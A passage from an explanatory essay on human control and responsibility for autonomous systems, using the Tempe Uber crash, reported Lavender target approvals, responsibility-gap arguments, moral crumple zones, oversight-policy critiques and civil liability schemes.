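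The two accounts also differ on when to look for control. A supervisor cut off by jamming has no causal power, so by Sterz and colleagues' test she cannot be effective while the link is down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find control in the decision to launch. A judge can reconcile the two accounts by applying Sterz and colleagues' conditions to each earlier decision as well as to the final seconds.

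| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Could the person have changed the outcome? | Records of the link and a timed trial of the override |
| Did she know enough to see that she should? | What was on her screen at the time, and her training |
| Could she act on her own judgment? | Her workload, the length of her shift and what happened to colleagues who intervened |
| Did she have a motive to ignore the risk? | Bonuses, quotas or a second role that conflicted with supervision |
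| Would the system have acted differently if the relevant fact had been different? | Tests that change only that fact |
| Who understood the system's limits and accepted responsibility for using it? | A named person, with dated evidence of both |

If the person could not have changed the outcome, she had control in name only, even if the answers to the other questions are good. The judge should then ask the same questions of whoever sent the system out, set its limits or decided to rely on supervision.

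### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel, ready in theory to take over. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

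| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software classes her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
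| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The car therefore failed the tracking test, because it could not respond to a fact as important as a person crossing the street.

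Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency stops, and the car gave no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

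Vasquez had a working override. The NTSB calculated that a driver already watching the road would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which was probably enough to prevent the crash. A driver who relied on the car's alert would have had 0.2 seconds, far too little to pass the time test. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip and looked up about one second before the impact.

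Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, Vasquez had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because she did not know anyone was in the road. Under tracing, this does not excuse her, because her ignorance resulted from her choice to watch her phone. Tracing also leads to Uber's managers, who had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one about five months earlier. They had installed cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

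The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case examined only one of the decisions that the NTSB had criticised. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. She eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson (2023) reports in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.

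### Reported target approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man.

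The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, a figure from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch a mistake only if the person was a woman. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

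The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The military and the officers both describe a human in the loop, but they disagree about whether that human made a judgment. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their practice. The military's records could largely settle the disagreement if they show how long each analyst kept a file open, which other sources they consulted and how many targets analysts refused. Outsiders have not seen such records, and the officers' accounts are hard to check because the officers are anonymous.

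If the officers are right, they had causal power, because a refusal would have stopped the strike. But with 20 seconds and a check of the target's sex, they knew too little to use that power well, so their approval was close to nominal. Their commanders had caused this, without any link failing, by leaving them too little time and asking too little of them. Tracing would then lead to whoever read the results of the sample, accepted an error rate of one in ten and authorised such brief checks, because that person had time to think and knew the likely result.

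### The responsibility gap

In both of these cases, investigators can at least name people whose decisions mattered. Some philosophers argue that with sufficiently autonomous machines this will become impossible. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and its steps are roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must be able to know how it will behave and to influence it.
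2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can know how it will behave.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over such a machine.
4. It would be unjust to hold someone responsible without control, so nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they cause.

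Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He began from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, then considered who that could be. He argued that the programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, and that the commander is not responsible if the weapon's choices do not follow from her orders. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons at all would be wrong.

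One reply to Sparrow's argument is that it demands too much foresight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result. Similarly, a man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is responsible when it bites someone, even if he could not have predicted whom it would bite. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon she cannot predict is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow's supporters can answer that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than killing a particular person, and that the victim's family is owed an answer for the killing. But the law already holds a drunk driver who kills someone responsible for the death, not only for drinking.

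The premise about learning is also weaker than it looks, because many systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Testers may be unable to predict when such a system will fail, but they can estimate how often it will. Designers can then be held responsible for releasing a system with an unacceptable failure rate, or for not measuring the rate.

Another reply is that the decision to deploy a weapon gives humans enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended. On this view, a commander who ignores the procedures is responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a commander can follow the procedures without understanding the weapon.

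They describe a gap that could arise even if everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will take it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. An army can close this gap, unlike the one Matthias describes, by training its commanders properly and refusing to deploy a weapon until a named person meets both requirements.

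The replies do not address one kind of case, in which a well-tested machine fails in a rare way although everyone involved took reasonable care. There may then be nobody to blame, just as when a sound brake breaks soon after an inspection. The victim still needs compensation, but that does not depend on finding someone guilty.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame the nearest person because someone has to be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

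One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

The operators made the accident worse, but they were relying on misleading and incomplete information. The control room instruments did not measure the relevant water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Two days earlier, maintenance workers had accidentally left valves closed on the backup water supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. A presidential commission identified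 many of these problems but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

A person who had no real choice may not feel responsible, even if her job description says she is. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and that their actions had less to do with the crash, than participants who had one. These feelings do not settle who is responsible, but tracing requires someone who recognises that the system's actions will be attributed to her, and an organisation cannot meet that requirement just by naming someone on a form.

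The idea of a moral crumple zone can also excuse too much. Vasquez fits Elish's description because she alone faced criminal charges for a crash with many causes. But she had the means to prevent it and a duty to watch the road. A supervisor blamed for a crash when jamming kept her stop command from leaving the ground station would be a much clearer case. The fair test is to compare how much blame a person receives with how much control she had.

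### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) extends this criticism to the law. Green examined 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff can overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

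Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat black defendants more harshly when they do. Letting people overrule the machine can therefore introduce new errors and biases.

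The second objection is that such rules make matters worse by reassuring the public. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people and then, when critics point out its errors, say that a person checks every result. If something goes wrong, the agency blames that person. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest an innocent black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the system bore more responsibility because they had decided to use it.

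Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, and accepts that better training and design may improve oversight. But even perfect oversight could not justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and might make such an algorithm harder to oppose.

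Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and Green mentions one in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. A legal requirement also gives courts something to enforce. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the European Union's highest court ruled that a score counted as a solely automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, so a company could not escape the law by adding a person who merely passed the score on.

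Green's evidence also comes mostly from people who judge predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Stopping a machine can be easier. An engineer who sees an agent deleting the wrong files can stop it without being better than the agent at sorting files. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the officers who described approving Lavender's targets than to someone standing next to a robot and holding its stop button.

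The demand for evidence before deployment is right in either case. Uber could have watched the recordings it already had to test whether a lone driver would stay attentive for hours. A rule requiring such a test would answer much of the first objection, though it would not stop an agency from using good oversight to defend a bad policy.

### A formal test of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to measure how much a person contributes to a decision. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. In their model, the person is the oracle. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results, and the option to stop the machine does not count.

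They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans a car journey:

| Arrangement | The person's part | The route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Can only let the machine finish or stop it | Offers one route, to take or leave |
| Endpoint action | Answers one real question at the end | Offers several routes to choose from |
| Involved interaction | Answers real questions throughout, with no fixed limit | Asks about the purpose of the trip and may suggest taking the train |

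Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action and preferably involved interaction, because a person who takes part throughout can notice problems earlier and bring in her own values. They add that the more often person and machine influence each other, the harder it becomes to say which of them caused a mistake. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but good records can reduce it by letting an engineer rerun a decision with one human answer changed.

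These categories help identify choices that have no effect. If an employer asks a supervisor 20 questions and the software ignores her answers, she has not contributed to the decision. But the categories are less suitable for emergencies. A driver who can only stop the car would fall under "trivial monitoring" even if she had an excellent brake and plenty of time, although stopping may be all that safety requires. The categories also treat a requirement for approval and a power to veto as the same if the person can only say yes or no. But when the link breaks, an action that requires approval is blocked, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead.

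The model also leaves out time, since an oracle answers instantly and never loses its connection. Chiodo and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate list of failures, including late warnings, poor training and unrealistic expectations. One example is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm did not show the employee on duty exactly where the fire was, and he was on his third day on the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

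They list fatigue among the causes of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB found no evidence of it. They also write that Uber escaped all legal liability, although the company reached a settlement with the victim's family.

### Who pays

Courts can make someone pay for harm without finding that person guilty of a crime. Criminal law usually asks what the accused knew, intended and was able to do, while civil law can require much less. Suppose a driverless delivery van loses its link in a tunnel and injures a cyclist, while a remote supervisor stares at a frozen picture. Three kinds of civil liability would treat them differently:

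| Scheme | What the cyclist has to show | How it treats the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator fault | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | She is not at fault for a command that could not arrive, but may be for sending the van into a tunnel known to block signals |
| Product liability | The van was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Her conduct matters little, and the lack of a safe response to a lost link may itself be the defect |
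| UK scheme for automated vehicles | The van caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer pays, whether or not she could have intervened |

**Operator fault** gives people a reason to be careful, and an employer usually has to pay for harm its staff carelessly cause. But an injured cyclist may get no compensation if everyone was careful. It also draws attention to the last person who touched the controls, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

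**Product liability** focuses on the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, but a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer may still win if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

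A court can divide responsibility between the person operating a system and the company that made it. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver had been using the company's Autopilot software and had reached for a phone he had dropped.

The UK scheme gives the human the most protection. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The car can signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time and must cope safely if she doesn't respond. If she ignores the signal, she becomes responsible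 as a driver again once that time runs out. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle on journeys with nobody in charge inside it. The delivery van's remote supervisor would not have the user-in-charge's immunity, which protects only someone in the vehicle, but prosecutors would still have to prove that she personally committed an offence. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

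The Act would not have protected Vasquez. A car that needs someone to watch the road and be ready to intervene does not count as driving itself, so a test driver in her position would remain responsible. This rule is sensible because it stops a company from claiming that its car needs no supervision while relying on a supervisor to prevent crashes. But it leaves test drivers responsible for monitoring an automated system, a task people do badly.

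Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases when several companies contributed to a failure and nobody can tell which of them caused it. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords considered workers who had developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the judges made each employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure.

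If a court applied the same approach to an autonomous system, it might assign 50% of a $1 million claim to the manufacturer, 40% to the company that used the system and 10% to the supplier of the communications link. The victim would lose $500,000 if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. Parliament saw this problem in the asbestos cases and changed the law within months, so that a victim of this cancer could recover the full amount from any one of the employers, which could then claim shares from the others. The same arrangement would suit autonomous systems better than making each company pay only its own share, because the companies are better placed than an injured person to work out how much each contributed.
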